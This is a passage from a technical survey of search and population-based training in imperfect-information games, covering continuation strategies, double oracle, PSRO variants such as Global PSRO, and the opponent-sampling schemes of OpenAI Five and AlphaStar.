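Winning these matches doesn't show that Modicum is hard to exploit, because neither opponent adapts to it. Based on the results in the shortened game, Brown and colleagues think it is probably far less exploitable than either opponent. But in the first two rounds, Modicum doesn't use the protection against earlier moves that the sufficiency result requires. Instead, it updates its beliefs about the opponent's cards by assuming that the opponent has played the equilibrium it computed. An opponent who knew this could mislead it by playing differently.

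### Valuing beliefs instead of positions

DeepStack, a poker program from 2017, handles the same problem without a list of opponent strategies. It assigns values to situations that include what each player believes about the other's cards. The values are well defined given those beliefs, and a neural network can learn to predict them.

However, DeepStack's network has to compute a more complex function. In no-limit hold'em it takes in more than 2,000 numbers and returns more than 1,000, compared with 34 and four for Modicum's network. The beliefs also change whenever the solver changes its strategy, so DeepStack's kind of search has to recalculate the values about 500 times for each decision, even with the best poker-specific solvers. With continuation strategies, one calculation per position is enough. DeepStack needed over a million core hours of computation, compared with under a thousand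 for Modicum. Brown and colleagues attribute the difference to DeepStack having to learn equilibrium values for every combination of beliefs, while Modicum needs only the values of best responses to one blueprint. They estimate that in large games, computing an equilibrium takes about 1,000 times as much computation as a best response.

DeepStack's approach has advantages too. It doesn't need a blueprint that is already close to equilibrium, and greater precision doesn't slow the search. With continuation strategies, solving time grows in proportion to the number of strategies in the list.

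Kovařík and colleagues show that the two approaches are closely related. A list of continuation strategies also assigns values to beliefs, because the opponent's best choice from the list depends on those beliefs. But the values are optimal only with respect to the strategies on the list.

### Pluribus and choices for every player

In Modicum's search, only the opponent chooses a continuation. The searching player must follow her blueprint after the search stops, even if a different plan would suit her situation better. Pluribus (2019), the first superhuman program for no-limit hold'em with more than two players, lets every player choose, including the searching player. Kroer and Sandholm (2020), in *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games*, call this the key technique in Pluribus, which Sandholm helped create. They say the choices keep the searching player from being too optimistic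 about the rest of the hand.

According to Drabent and colleagues, Pluribus also made its continuation strategies by changing the blueprint in fixed, hand-written ways. Letting every player choose among these strategies increases the number of payoffs, because each combination of choices has its own. Two players with ten strategies each have 100 combinations, while six players with four each have 4⁶ = 4,096.

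The sufficiency result applies only to two-player zero-sum games, so it doesn't cover Pluribus. With more players, even an equilibrium strategy can lose heavily if several rivals deviate at once. Pluribus is therefore evidence that continuation strategies help a program win in practice, but not that they make the program hard to exploit.

### Learning the set during training

A poker expert can name a few useful biases, such as folding more or raising more, but in other games it may be unclear which biases matter. *Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček, Burch and Lisý, 2023) introduced SePoT, which finds useful biases automatically while a neural network learns to play. In the paper's experiments, the network learns with R-NaD, the algorithm used to train DeepNash.

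Each training step changes the network's strategy slightly, usually improving it against the current opponent. SePoT records the direction of that change along each practice game and compares it with a stored set of directions, ten in the experiments. It then moves only the closest stored direction towards the new one. Over time, the stored directions come to represent the main ways the strategy has been changing. Adding one of them to the network's strategy, with a fixed step size, gives a continuation strategy.

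A second network, the critic, estimates what the player would earn from each position against each of the ten altered strategies if she followed the main network. Kubíček and colleagues train the critic on the practice games that R-NaD already plays, reweighting the results to account for how likely each altered strategy would have been to make the same moves. Training the critic therefore needs no extra games and no search.

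During play, the program searches only when the rest of the game is small enough, and otherwise follows the main network. Search can correct mistakes like one the R-NaD network makes in Battleships. In one position on a 5 × 5 board, only five squares are worth shooting at, but after three days of training the network still chose them less than 45% of the time.

Kubíček and colleagues played R-NaD with SePoT's search against R-NaD without it, in over 100,000 games for each version of Goofspiel and Battleships. With searches limited to 100,000 possible histories (sequences of moves), the average rewards for the searching side were:

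| Game | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Goofspiel, 8 cards, random prize order | 0.031 |
| Goofspiel, 13 cards, descending prize order | 0.035 |
| Goofspiel, 13 cards, random prize order | 0.014 |
| Battleships, 3 × 3 | 0.065 |
| Battleships, 5 × 5 | 0.835 |
| Battleships, 7 × 7 | 0.421 |

A reward of 0.835 means winning about 92% of the games, since a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. The gains in Goofspiel are small because most of its positions exceed the size limit, so the program rarely searches. In Battleships, each shot reveals information, and the remaining game soon becomes small enough to search. Since the opponent didn't search, the results don't show how much of the gain came from the ten continuation strategies.

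The exploitability tests used Leduc poker and five-card Goofspiel. In both games, the strategy produced by the search was no more exploitable than the network's. In Goofspiel, looking two moves ahead worked about as well as looking three moves ahead, and both worked better than looking one move ahead.

Another test compared the learned directions with 22 changes that Kubíček and colleagues had designed by hand for Goofspiel, such as playing high cards more often. The search was less exploitable with the hand-made set. That set was larger and used knowledge of the game, so the result isn't surprising, but it shows that the learned set lacked something useful. Kubíček and colleagues say that the quality of the learned directions is not guaranteed.

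### Clustering gradients

Drabent and colleagues adapted SePoT's way of building a set of strategies, which they call gradient cluster transformations, for their tests on payoff tables. They run R-NaD and collect its gradients, the directions in which it changes the strategy. They rescale the gradients to the same length and group them into k clusters. Then they take a gradient from the centre of each cluster, multiply it by a chosen factor (0.3 in their tests) and add it to a base strategy, such as an approximate equilibrium.

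Unlike the bias approach, the method adds to probabilities instead of multiplying them, so it can introduce actions that the base strategy never uses. But the gradients come from a search for an equilibrium, so they may still miss strategies that matter only for punishing mistakes. The method did poorly in Blotto with portfolios that apply to the whole game. A search that lets the opponent choose separately in each information set could do better with the same directions.

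### Successors in 2025 and 2026

SePoT can't search when too many hidden situations are possible. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) addresses this with LAMIR, which learns a simplified model of the game from practice games. The model groups similar information sets and keeps at most a fixed number of groups per player in each publicly visible situation. Where the search stops, both players choose a continuation, so the value network has to predict a payoff for every pair of choices. LAMIR also changes how the directions adapt, so that each training step moves all of them and moves the closest ones most.

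Kubíček and Lisý tested LAMIR against R-NaD in Goofspiel with the bids hidden. They grouped information sets either by the legal actions or by how the R-NaD network would play in them. LAMIR's win rates were:

| Cards | Grouped by legal actions | Grouped by R-NaD strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54% | 62% |
| 13 | 61% | 58% |
| 15 | 80% | 62% |

SePoT had won only 52% of its games with 13 cards, probably because it hardly ever searched. In games small enough to check, LAMIR was less exploitable than R-NaD as long as the model kept enough groups. LAMIR isn't designed for games with chance events, so it can't yet be used for poker. Grouping can also make a player forget things she knew earlier. In games such as Battleships and Stratego, the solver may then fail to reach an equilibrium even of the simplified game.

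*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) presents a newer method that doesn't use continuation strategies. It keeps training the network during play, using practice games that start from the current situation and run to the end. The opponent's strategy also changes during this training, so it isn't limited to a list of options. A small temporary network lets the opponent either enter the practice game or take a fixed payoff, which guards against the possibility that the opponent played differently earlier. In Battleships, the method won over 80% of games against an opponent that did no extra training.

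Kubicek and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage that extra training can do if a penalty keeps the new strategies close to the original ones. When the method solves the entire game, the new exploitability is at most

ε + M · √(4ε/η),

where ε is the exploitability of the original strategies, M is the largest payoff and η is the strength of the penalty. The bound is loose. With ε = 0.01, M = 1 and η = 0.2, it allows an exploitability of up to 0.46. It also doesn't carry over to the full game when the program retrains only from the current situation, and in that case exploitability can rise further.

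## Growing the set with best responses: double oracle and PSRO

Continuation strategies are variations on a blueprint, so they require computing a decent strategy before the search begins. Double oracle and PSRO can instead start from a single arbitrary strategy and grow the set by adding best responses, which are exact in double oracle and learned in PSRO.

### Double oracle step by step

McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, developed double oracle for a robot that must cross a building unseen. The robot chooses a path and its opponent chooses where to put a sensor. There are far too many paths for a payoff table, but a standard shortest-path search finds the best path against any given mixture of sensor placements. A routine that finds best responses like this is called an oracle, and the algorithm uses one for each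 player:

1. Give each player a set with one arbitrary strategy in it.
2. Find an equilibrium of the restricted game, in which both players must stay within their sets.
3. Find each player's best response, from the full game, to the other's equilibrium strategy.
4. If neither response improves on the restricted equilibrium, stop. Otherwise add the responses to the sets and go back to step 2.

Step 3 also shows how far the current strategies are from equilibrium. If the row player's best response earns b against the column player's current mixture, the game's value is at most b, because the column player can hold the row player to b by playing that mixture. If the column player's best response holds the row player's current mixture to a, the value is at least a. The gap b − a is the NashConv of the pair, so a developer can stop early once it is small enough.

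In rock-paper-scissors, with both players starting from Rock, the algorithm runs as follows:

| Round | Each player's set | Restricted equilibrium | Best response | Bounds on the value | Population exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Always Rock | Paper | −1 to 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, Paper | Always Paper | Scissors | −1 to 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | Rock, Paper, Scissors | 1/3 each | Any, earning 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 |

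Double oracle finds responses in the same order as a learner that trains only against its latest version. That learner would then go back to Rock, but double oracle has kept all three strategies and can mix them. The set has improved by round 2 because it allows a safer mixture of Rock and Paper, but the restricted equilibrium doesn't use that mixture, so the bounds don't move until the last round.

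When neither oracle finds an improvement, both bounds equal the restricted game's value, so the restricted equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game. The algorithm always reaches this point in a finite game, because each earlier round adds at least one new strategy. The number of rounds needed is an open question.

McMahan and colleagues used double oracle to solve seven versions of the robot problem, and each took only 14 to 47 rounds. On a grid of 135 by 113 cells with 92 possible sensor placements, double oracle needed 30 rounds and 18 seconds. A linear program for the whole game took 8,713 seconds, partly because it ran short of memory. They also tried a single-oracle version, in which only the robot's set grows and the opponent can use every placement. This leaves one side unrestricted, as in the game that defines portfolio exploitability. The single-oracle version was slower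 on all seven problems because it has to store every placement, including the many that a good opponent never uses.

### What PSRO changes

No routine finds exact best responses in a game like StarCraft. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced PSRO, which replaces the exact oracle with reinforcement learning. Before each training game, PSRO draws an opponent from the stored strategies according to the meta-strategy. The stored strategies don't change during training, so the learner faces an ordinary single-player problem. After training, PSRO adds the learned strategy to the stored set and plays sample games to fill in the new entries of the payoff table.

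PSRO also leaves the choice of meta-strategy open. Several older methods turn out to be special cases:

| Meta-strategy | Method |
|---|---|
| All weight on the newest stored strategy | Iterated best response |
| Equal weight on all stored strategies | Fictitious play |
| Equilibrium of the restricted game | Double oracle |
| All weight on the strategy still in training | Independent reinforcement learning |

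Lanctot and colleagues were concerned that a learner that meets only opponents from the restricted equilibrium gets no practice in parts of the game those opponents never reach. The same weakness makes equilibrium support a poor portfolio. As a compromise, they give every stored strategy a minimum probability. With ten strategies and an exploration setting of 0.1, for example, each gets at least 0.01.

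Their main rule of this kind is projected replicator dynamics. It changes the probability x of each stored strategy at the rate

x × (the strategy's payoff − the average payoff),

so strategies that do better than average gain weight. Whenever a probability falls below the minimum, the rule moves the mixture to the nearest one that respects it.

If double oracle finds no improving response, none exists, so the algorithm can stop. PSRO lacks this reliable stopping test because it learns its responses, and a training run may find no improvement only because the learner needed more games.

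Training one response after another is also slow. Lanctot and colleagues therefore built a parallel version, Deep Cognitive Hierarchies, which fixes the number of strategies in advance and trains them all at once, each against slightly outdated copies of the ones below it. It trades some accuracy for speed. It also avoids storing the payoff table, which has Kⁿ entries for n players with K strategies each. Its memory use is proportional to n²K² instead, which saves a lot of memory with many players but none with two.

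### When the set stays small

Double oracle can't finish until the two sets contain all the strategies used in at least one equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, that means all three moves. Lanctot and colleagues cite evidence that, in many games, equilibria need fewer strategies as play gets longer and reveals more of the hidden information. Zhang and Sandholm (2024) write in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that tens or hundreds of rounds are usually enough for strong play, even in games with too many states to list.

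This is why researchers keep using the method when one side has too many strategies to enumerate. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) applies it to a game in which defenders choose which parts of a map each of them can observe. The paper gives an upper bound of 2^(defenders × locations) on the number of defensive strategies, which is about 10¹⁸ for three defenders and 20 locations.

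Some games need an enormous set to solve exactly. Suppose one player picks a string of k bits and the other wins only by guessing it. This is the number-matching game with 2ᵏ numbers, and its equilibrium uses all of them, so with 20 bits double oracle would need more than a million strategies per player. An approximate solution needs far fewer. Zhang and Sandholm show that the players take turns adding the same strings, and that after about 2t rounds neither can gain more than roughly 1/t of the payoff range by switching. With a hundred strings each, that gain is at most about 1% of the range.

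### An equilibrium of one strategy, found last

Zhang and Sandholm wanted an example without this excuse, in which the equilibrium is tiny and even an approximate answer takes exponentially long. They found it in what they call the bigger-number game. Two players each choose a whole number from 0 to n − 1. The bigger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is bigger by exactly one. With n = 4, the row player's payoffs are:

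| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| **1** | 2 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| **2** | 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| **3** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

A player who picks the biggest number, 3, never loses, so the only equilibrium is for both players to pick it. A portfolio containing only this strategy would also be perfect, because a player who trains against it learns to pick 3 and has an exploitability of 0.

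Double oracle adds strategy n − 1 last. If both players start with only 0, the best response is 1, which wins 2 points, while 2 and 3 win only 1. In the restricted game with 0 and 1, both players choose 1. The best response to that is 2, and so on up to n − 1. Until that final addition, a player using the restricted equilibrium loses 2 points to a best response, which is the maximum possible loss, so stopping early leaves the player as exploitable as at the start.

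The number of rounds double oracle needs grows exponentially with the length of the game's description, because the game can be described so briefly. The players can write their numbers in binary and choose one bit at a time without seeing each other's choices. Scoring only requires tracking who is ahead and whether the final difference could still be exactly one, so the description grows in proportion to the number of bits. Twenty bits give 1,048,576 numbers. If each player starts from a random number, the larger of the two is on average two thirds of the way up the range, and double oracle still needs about 350,000 rounds or more.

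A different meta-strategy wouldn't help here. If the biggest number in a mixture of stored numbers is m, every number above m beats the whole mixture, but m + 1 earns an extra point whenever the opponent plays m, so the best response is never higher than m + 1, whatever the weights. An inexact response could do better, since a learner that happened to settle on a much bigger number would skip most of the numbers in between.

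The number of rounds double oracle needs also depends on how the oracle breaks ties. Without the bonus for winning by one, every number above m is an equally good response, and double oracle is slow only if the oracle always returns the smallest. If the oracle chose among them at random, double oracle would finish the million-number game in fewer than 20 rounds on average.

For games written out as a tree of moves, the usual form for poker, Zhang and Sandholm's lower bound on the number of rounds in zero-sum games assumes the worst possible choice of starting strategies, restricted equilibria and best responses. Two variants, sequence-form double oracle (2014) and extensive-form double oracle (2021), avoid the problem in such games by letting players recombine parts of their stored strategies at individual decision points instead of choosing among whole plans. This keeps the number of rounds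 at most polynomial in the size of the tree, but the tree for full-size poker is so large that the bound is still not a practical limit.

### Rules that see only the restricted game

In the bigger-number game the best responses themselves are at fault. In other games, good responses are available but the meta-strategy doesn't lead to them. Consider rock-paper-scissors with wins worth 2 points and a fourth action, Shield, which beats each of the others by 1:

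| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −2 | 2 | −1 |
| **Paper** | 2 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −2 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| **Shield** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Shield never loses, so always playing it is the equilibrium. A learner that starts from Rock and responds only to its newest strategy never finds Shield. Paper earns 2 against Rock, Scissors earns 2 against Paper, and Rock earns 2 against Scissors, while Shield earns only 1 against each, so the learner cycles through the other three. Double oracle finds Shield only after it has added Paper and Scissors and the restricted equilibrium has become the even mixture of Rock, Paper and Scissors.

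Zhang and colleagues, who developed Global PSRO, prove that these two failures are unavoidable for any rule that computes the meta-strategy from the payoffs among stored strategies alone. For every such rule and every number N, there is a symmetric zero-sum game with N strategies on which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding all N strategies, even if every response is exact.

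The proof builds the game one strategy at a time, to suit the rule. Zhang and colleagues look at the mixture the rule produces for the strategies so far, then choose payoffs for a new strategy that meet three conditions:

- It is the best response to the current mixture, so PSRO adds it next.
- It was not a best response to any earlier mixture, so PSRO could not have added it sooner.
- It beats every strategy already in the game.

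These conditions are linear inequalities, and Zhang and colleagues show that they have a solution as long as the current mixture is less exploitable than every earlier one. The last strategy built beats all the others, so it is the equilibrium, and PSRO finds it last. If a stored strategy is already a best response to the mixture the rule produces, PSRO adds a copy of that strategy and makes no progress, and if this keeps happening, it never reaches equilibrium.

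The construction depends on the rule, so the theorem doesn't show that a single game defeats every rule. For any odd number S up to N, Zhang and colleagues also construct a game whose equilibrium uses S strategies. The given rule is as slow on this game as before, but a rule made for the game needs at most S + 2 additions. With N = 100 and S = 1, that means at most three additions instead of 99. No developer could use the faster rule, because it requires the payoffs of strategies PSRO hasn't found yet, but it shows how much PSRO could gain from information outside the restricted game.

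### Choosing what to add

Suppose a population in the Shield game contains Rock and Paper. The restricted equilibrium is Paper, so standard PSRO adds Scissors. Population exploitability stays at 1, because the best mixture of Rock and Paper loses 1 to Shield, and so does the best mixture of all three. Adding Shield instead would have reduced exploitability to 0.

One alternative, PSD-PSRO by Yao and colleagues, rewards novelty. It still trains each response against the meta-strategy, but it also samples strategies from the policy hull, the set of all mixtures of stored strategies, and gives the learner a bonus for acting differently from them. It uses mixtures because a new strategy that reproduces a mixture of old ones adds nothing to the population. Yao and colleagues prove that, with exact optimisation, each addition enlarges the hull until population exploitability reaches 0.

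Their result doesn't establish how useful each addition is. Neither Scissors nor Shield can be reproduced by mixing Rock and Paper, so novelty gives no reason to prefer Shield, and Scissors earns more against Paper. A player who always resigned immediately would also be very different from the rest of the population without being a useful addition.

Anytime PSRO, from McAleer and colleagues, instead changes the opponent by training the response against the least exploitable mixture of stored strategies. One procedure for finding that mixture shifts weight towards the stored strategies that do best against an opposing network, while the network keeps training against the current mixture. The network can play any strategy in the full game, so the method uses information that the restricted payoffs don't contain.

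In the Shield game this is enough. If Rock has a probability of 1/3 and Paper 2/3, Paper and Scissors each earn 2/3 against the mixture and Shield earns 1, so Shield is added next. Shield is also added for any other probability of Rock between 1/4 and 1/2, the range that gives exactly the least exploitable mixtures. But in general, the best response to a population's least exploitable mixture need not be the strategy that improves the population most.

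Global PSRO tests that improvement directly. Each round has two phases:

1. **Exploration.** The program forms 16 mixtures of the stored strategies, one from a standard rule such as the restricted equilibrium and 15 at random. It trains a response to each.
2. **Selection.** It adds each response to the population on a trial basis and estimates the population exploitability that would result. It keeps the response with the lowest estimate, along with the opponent strategy it trained to make that estimate.

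Random mixtures work because a best response usually stays the best when the mixture changes slightly, so a whole region of mixtures leads to each useful response. A quarter of all mixtures of Rock and Paper lead to Shield, so there is about a 99% chance that at least one of 15 random mixtures will. The selection phase would then choose Shield over Scissors, because adding Scissors leaves population exploitability at 1.

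Because training 16 separate networks would take too much compute, Global PSRO trains a single network that takes the mixture as an input and adapts its play to it. It uses a second shared network for the estimates.

Those estimates can be wrong in a way that matters. If the best mixture found for an enlarged population hardly uses the new strategy, the population can't have improved much, and a low estimate probably means that the opposing network trained badly. Global PSRO therefore ranks the candidates by

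estimate + (1 − p) × (old estimate − e),

where p is the new strategy's probability in the mixture, the old estimate is the one for the population before the addition, and e is what the new opposing network earns against the old mixture. The penalty is large when the new strategy is barely used and the network can't match what an earlier one achieved.

On their constructed games, Zhang and colleagues prove that the method with exact responses needs at most

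2 + 2S / (1 − (1 − c)ᴷ⁻¹)

additions on average, where K is the number of mixtures and c is the smallest chance that one random mixture leads to a given missing equilibrium strategy. With S = 1 and K = 16, this is about 4 additions if c is 1/4 and about 16 if c is 1/100. If the useful regions are tiny, random sampling will rarely find them. In the bigger-number game they don't exist at all, because no mixture leads more than one number up. Global PSRO adds two strategies per round there, so it could climb two numbers at a time.

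### The comparison on Goofspiel

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Liar's Dice and Goofspiel with 5 and 13 cards. All methods had the same total number of steps in the game, including those that Global PSRO spent on its estimates. Its 16 candidates also had to share the training budget of a single response. In 13-card Goofspiel, the estimated population exploitability after various numbers of steps was:

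| Method | 19.2 million | 38.4 million | 76.8 million | 153.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.160 | 0.056 | 0.046 |
| PSRO with restricted Nash | 0.579 | 0.411 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| PSD-PSRO, equal weights | 0.554 | 0.341 | 0.281 | 0.149 |
| NeuPL with AlphaRank | 0.244 | 0.212 | 0.169 | 0.132 |

NeuPL stores the whole population in one shared network. AlphaRank, which *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) brought into PSRO, weights strategies by how well they would do in a model of evolution. NeuPL with AlphaRank had the lowest exploitability at the first checkpoint, but by 38.4 million steps Global PSRO's exploitability was already below standard PSRO's final level.

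The final results for the other combinations show how little the choice of a restricted-game rule can settle:

| Meta-strategy | PSRO | PSD-PSRO | NeuPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Nash | 0.193 | 0.211 | 0.142 |
| Projected replicator dynamics | 0.366 | 0.309 | 0.334 |
| AlphaRank | 0.178 | 0.160 | 0.132 |
| Equal weights | 0.230 | 0.149 | 0.170 |

The diversity bonus improved results with three rules and slightly worsened them with restricted Nash. Projected replicator dynamics, the rule Lanctot and colleagues designed to avoid overfitting, came last in every column. None of the twelve combinations came close to 0.046.

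All these figures are estimates, because computing population exploitability exactly in Goofspiel takes too much computation. To estimate it, Zhang and colleagues used a longer run of the procedure that Anytime PSRO and Global PSRO use in training. An estimate is too low if the opposing network misses the best reply, and too high if the mixture isn't the best available. This noise shows in Global PSRO's estimate, which rises from 0.056 to 0.084 between 76.8 and 96 million steps, although adding strategies can never raise the true figure. With only four runs per method, small differences in the table mean little, but the gap between Global PSRO and the rest is large. Global PSRO also had the lowest population exploitability in Leduc poker and Liar's Dice.

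The exception was Kuhn poker, where PSRO with restricted Nash was competitive with Global PSRO and sometimes slightly better. Because Kuhn poker is so small, the restricted game soon resembles the full one. Information from outside the restricted game then helps little, and computing Global PSRO's estimates mostly uses up training steps.

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time in the four smaller games to see which mattered. Results worsened most when they trained only the response to the restricted equilibrium, which left nothing to select from, and when they trained all 16 candidates but picked one at random. The random pick drew on the same variety of candidates as the full method, so variety alone doesn't explain the gains. Replacing the estimates with exact values, without counting them against the budget, helped only modestly. Adding a diversity bonus to the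 exploration phase helped most in Leduc poker and had small or inconsistent effects elsewhere.

### Keeping old weights and sharing games

Double oracle solves each restricted game from scratch. Online Double Oracle, which Dinh and colleagues published in 2022, instead adjusts the players' weights a little in every round and adds best responses along the way. Its exploitability after T rounds is at most on the order of √(k ln k / T), where k is the size of the larger of the two players' final strategy sets. *Virtual Double Oracle* improves this bound to √(k/T) by changing how the algorithm handles each new strategy.

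When a new strategy is added, Online Double Oracle resets all the weights to equal values. Virtual Double Oracle instead gives the new strategy the weight it would have had if it had been in the set from the start. This takes little computation, because a strategy's total payoff against all past opponents equals the number of rounds times its payoff against their average strategy. Suppose two stored strategies have weights 2 and 1, and the new one gets a weight of 3. The three probabilities become 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, which keeps the 2 to 1 ratio between the first two, while a reset would make them all 1/3.

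The new rate improves on the old one by a factor of √(ln k), or about 2.1 for a set of 100 strategies. Under both rates, doubling the size of the set at least doubles the number of rounds needed for the same accuracy. The new rate assumes that the total disruption from adding strategies grows no faster than k, which the paper supports with measurements but doesn't prove. It also covers only opponents within the discovered sets, so a strategy nobody has found yet could still exploit the result. Neither rate contradicts the exponential lower bounds, because k itself can be exponentially large.

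In Kuhn poker, Virtual Double Oracle needed about 20 best-response queries to find sets whose restricted equilibrium had almost no exploitability, compared with about 55 for the version that resets. But with deliberately imperfect responses, it ended up more exploitable than the resetting version in Leduc poker and four-card Goofspiel, because it had put too much weight on strategies that looked good early on. Discounting past records fixed this, but the best discount varied between games and the researchers chose it after seeing the results.

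Playing the training games often takes more resources than any other part of PSRO. With two players, PSRO normally trains two responses per round, each on its own games. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) record one batch of games between the two current meta-strategies and train both responses on it. In 100 rounds of PSRO on Leduc poker, this cut the number of training games from 2 million to 1 million.

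On its own, the shared batch worked in Kuhn poker but stalled in Leduc, because recorded games don't show what would have happened after moves nobody made. Bighashdel and colleagues got close to PSRO's accuracy by having each player follow the half-trained response part of the time while recording games. Training separate responses every tenth round closed the remaining gap.

They also prove that mixing in other play with probability δ adds at most 2Rδ to the distance from equilibrium, where R is the payoff range. The best setting in Leduc was δ = 0.5, but the bound then equals R and guarantees nothing, so the support for that setting is purely experimental.

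### Responses written as programs

A response can be a program instead of a neural network. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write the responses. In each of 20 rounds, the model received the rules of the game and the source code or a description of the opponents in the restricted equilibrium, and wrote a program to beat them. In some versions, it then revised the program based on its score. The strongest version used AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to propose many changes to programs and keeps the ones that score well.

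The test games were 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors and 100 hands of Leduc poker, long enough for a program to detect and exploit an opponent's habits. Hennes and colleagues measured the worst average result against a fixed group of opponents, 43 competition programs in rock-paper-scissors and three strategies in Leduc:

| Method | Worst loss, rock-paper-scissors | Worst loss, Leduc poker |
|---|---|---|
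| Programs, improved by AlphaEvolve | 25.2 | 4.4 |
| Programs, written in one attempt from descriptions | 66.7 | 19.6 |
| PSRO with neural networks | 423.2 | 58.4 |

These losses are lower bounds on exploitability, since an opponent written to beat one of these programs could do much better against it than the fixed group does. In rock-paper-scissors, playing uniformly at random is unexploitable, so a small worst loss is impressive only if the program also beats weak opponents.

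The results depended heavily on which opponents the language model was shown. When it was shown none, the worst loss in rock-paper-scissors rose to 614. Showing it only the opponents with enough weight in the restricted equilibrium generally worked less well than always showing it the top five. Hennes and colleagues suggest that the equilibrium often puts nearly all its weight on the newest program, so the model was shown a single opponent and wrote a narrow counter to it. The same happens in round 2 of double oracle on rock-paper-scissors, where Paper is the only opponent. Showing the model five opponents makes the new program more robust, even if four of them have almost no weight in the equilibrium.

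## Leagues, past versions and regularised self-play

Most learners have to play against their opponents, rather than read a list of them as a language model can. A single game of StarCraft II or Dota 2 involves thousands of decisions, and the learners keep changing as they play, so developers can't solve a new payoff table after each change. The best-known programs for these games choose opponents by simpler rules, based mostly on win rates.

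### OpenAI Five and its earlier selves

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions two games to nil in April 2019 after ten months of training. It learned without human games. It played its latest version in 80% of its training games and an older version in the other 20%. Playing older versions was meant to prevent "strategy collapse", in which an agent forgets how to handle most opponents because a narrow set of strategies is enough to beat its immediate predecessor.

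The system saved a copy of the agent every ten training iterations and gave each copy i a quality score qᵢ. It drew copy i with probability pᵢ, proportional to e^(qᵢ). Whenever the current agent beat that copy, the score fell:

qᵢ ← qᵢ − 0.01 / (N × pᵢ),

where N is the number of stored copies. If the copy won, its score stayed the same. Each new copy started with the highest score in the pool.

Dividing by pᵢ corrects for how often a copy plays. A copy that plays half as often loses twice as many points per defeat, so on average, how fast its score falls depends only on how often the agent beats it. A copy that always loses falls one point behind a copy that always wins after about 100N games against past versions, by which point it plays about 2.7 times less often. Old copies soon dropped out of use when the agent was improving quickly, and the agent met a wider range of them when progress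 slowed. The rule reacts slowly when the agent forgets how to beat an old copy, because scores never rise and the copy regains its share of games only as other scores fall.

OpenAI then let the public look for weaknesses. Over four days, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games against OpenAI Five, and 29 teams won 42 of them. That is a low rate of defeat, although the human side abandoned 3,140 of the 7,215 games that OpenAI Five won. The low rate is also hard to credit to the 20% of training games played against past versions, because Berner and colleagues chose many details of the training for historical reasons or after preliminary trials.

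### AlphaStar's league

OpenAI Five's stored opponents were all past versions of itself, trained to win. The final version of AlphaStar added opponents trained to expose flaws in the main agent (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). DeepMind (2019) compares them to a friend who helps a player practise and doesn't need to be good against anyone else.

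The league trained twelve agents at once for 44 days, and frozen copies of them brought its membership to almost 900 players. All twelve started from networks that had learned to imitate human games. They were of three kinds:

- **Main agents**, one for each of StarCraft's three races, are the ones meant to play in the end. They spend 35% of their games on self-play and 50% on past players from the whole league. The remaining 15% go to past main exploiters and to old main agents that they can no longer beat. They never restart.
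- **Main exploiters**, also one per race, train against the current main agents. If a main exploiter wins less than 20% of the time, it plays some of its games against older and easier main agents. It joins the league as a frozen player once it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after four billion steps, and then restarts from the human-imitating network.
- **League exploiters**, two per race, look for strategies that nobody in the league can beat. They train against all past players and join the league after beating every one of them more than 70% of the time, or after two billion steps. They then restart with probability 25%.

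Exploiters can add strategies that the league lacks, which reweighting its existing members cannot do. If a league holds only Rock and Paper, its main agent settles on Paper however the league mixes the two. An exploiter training against that agent learns Scissors, and the main agent then has to deal with Scissors too.

### Sampling opponents by win rate

With hundreds of stored players, choosing evenly wastes most games on opponents that the agent already beats. AlphaStar uses prioritised fictitious self-play, which picks stored opponent B with probability

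f(w_B) / Σ f(w_C),

where w_B is the learner's win rate against B and the sum runs over every candidate C. The default weighting is f(w) = (1 − w)ᵖ, which favours the hardest opponents, more strongly as p increases. An alternative, f(w) = w(1 − w), favours opponents of about the learner's own strength. Main exploiters and struggling main agents use the alternative, since an opponent who wins every game teaches them little.

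Suppose a learner wins 90% of its games against A, 50% against B and 20% against C. With p = 2, the weights are 0.1² = 0.01, 0.5² = 0.25 and 0.8² = 0.64. They add up to 0.90, so C gets 0.64/0.90, or 71% of the games. The other rules divide the games as follows:

| Rule | A (90% wins) | B (50% wins) | C (20% wins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| (1 − w) | 7% | 36% | 57% |
| (1 − w)² | 1% | 28% | 71% |
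| w(1 − w) | 18% | 50% | 32% |

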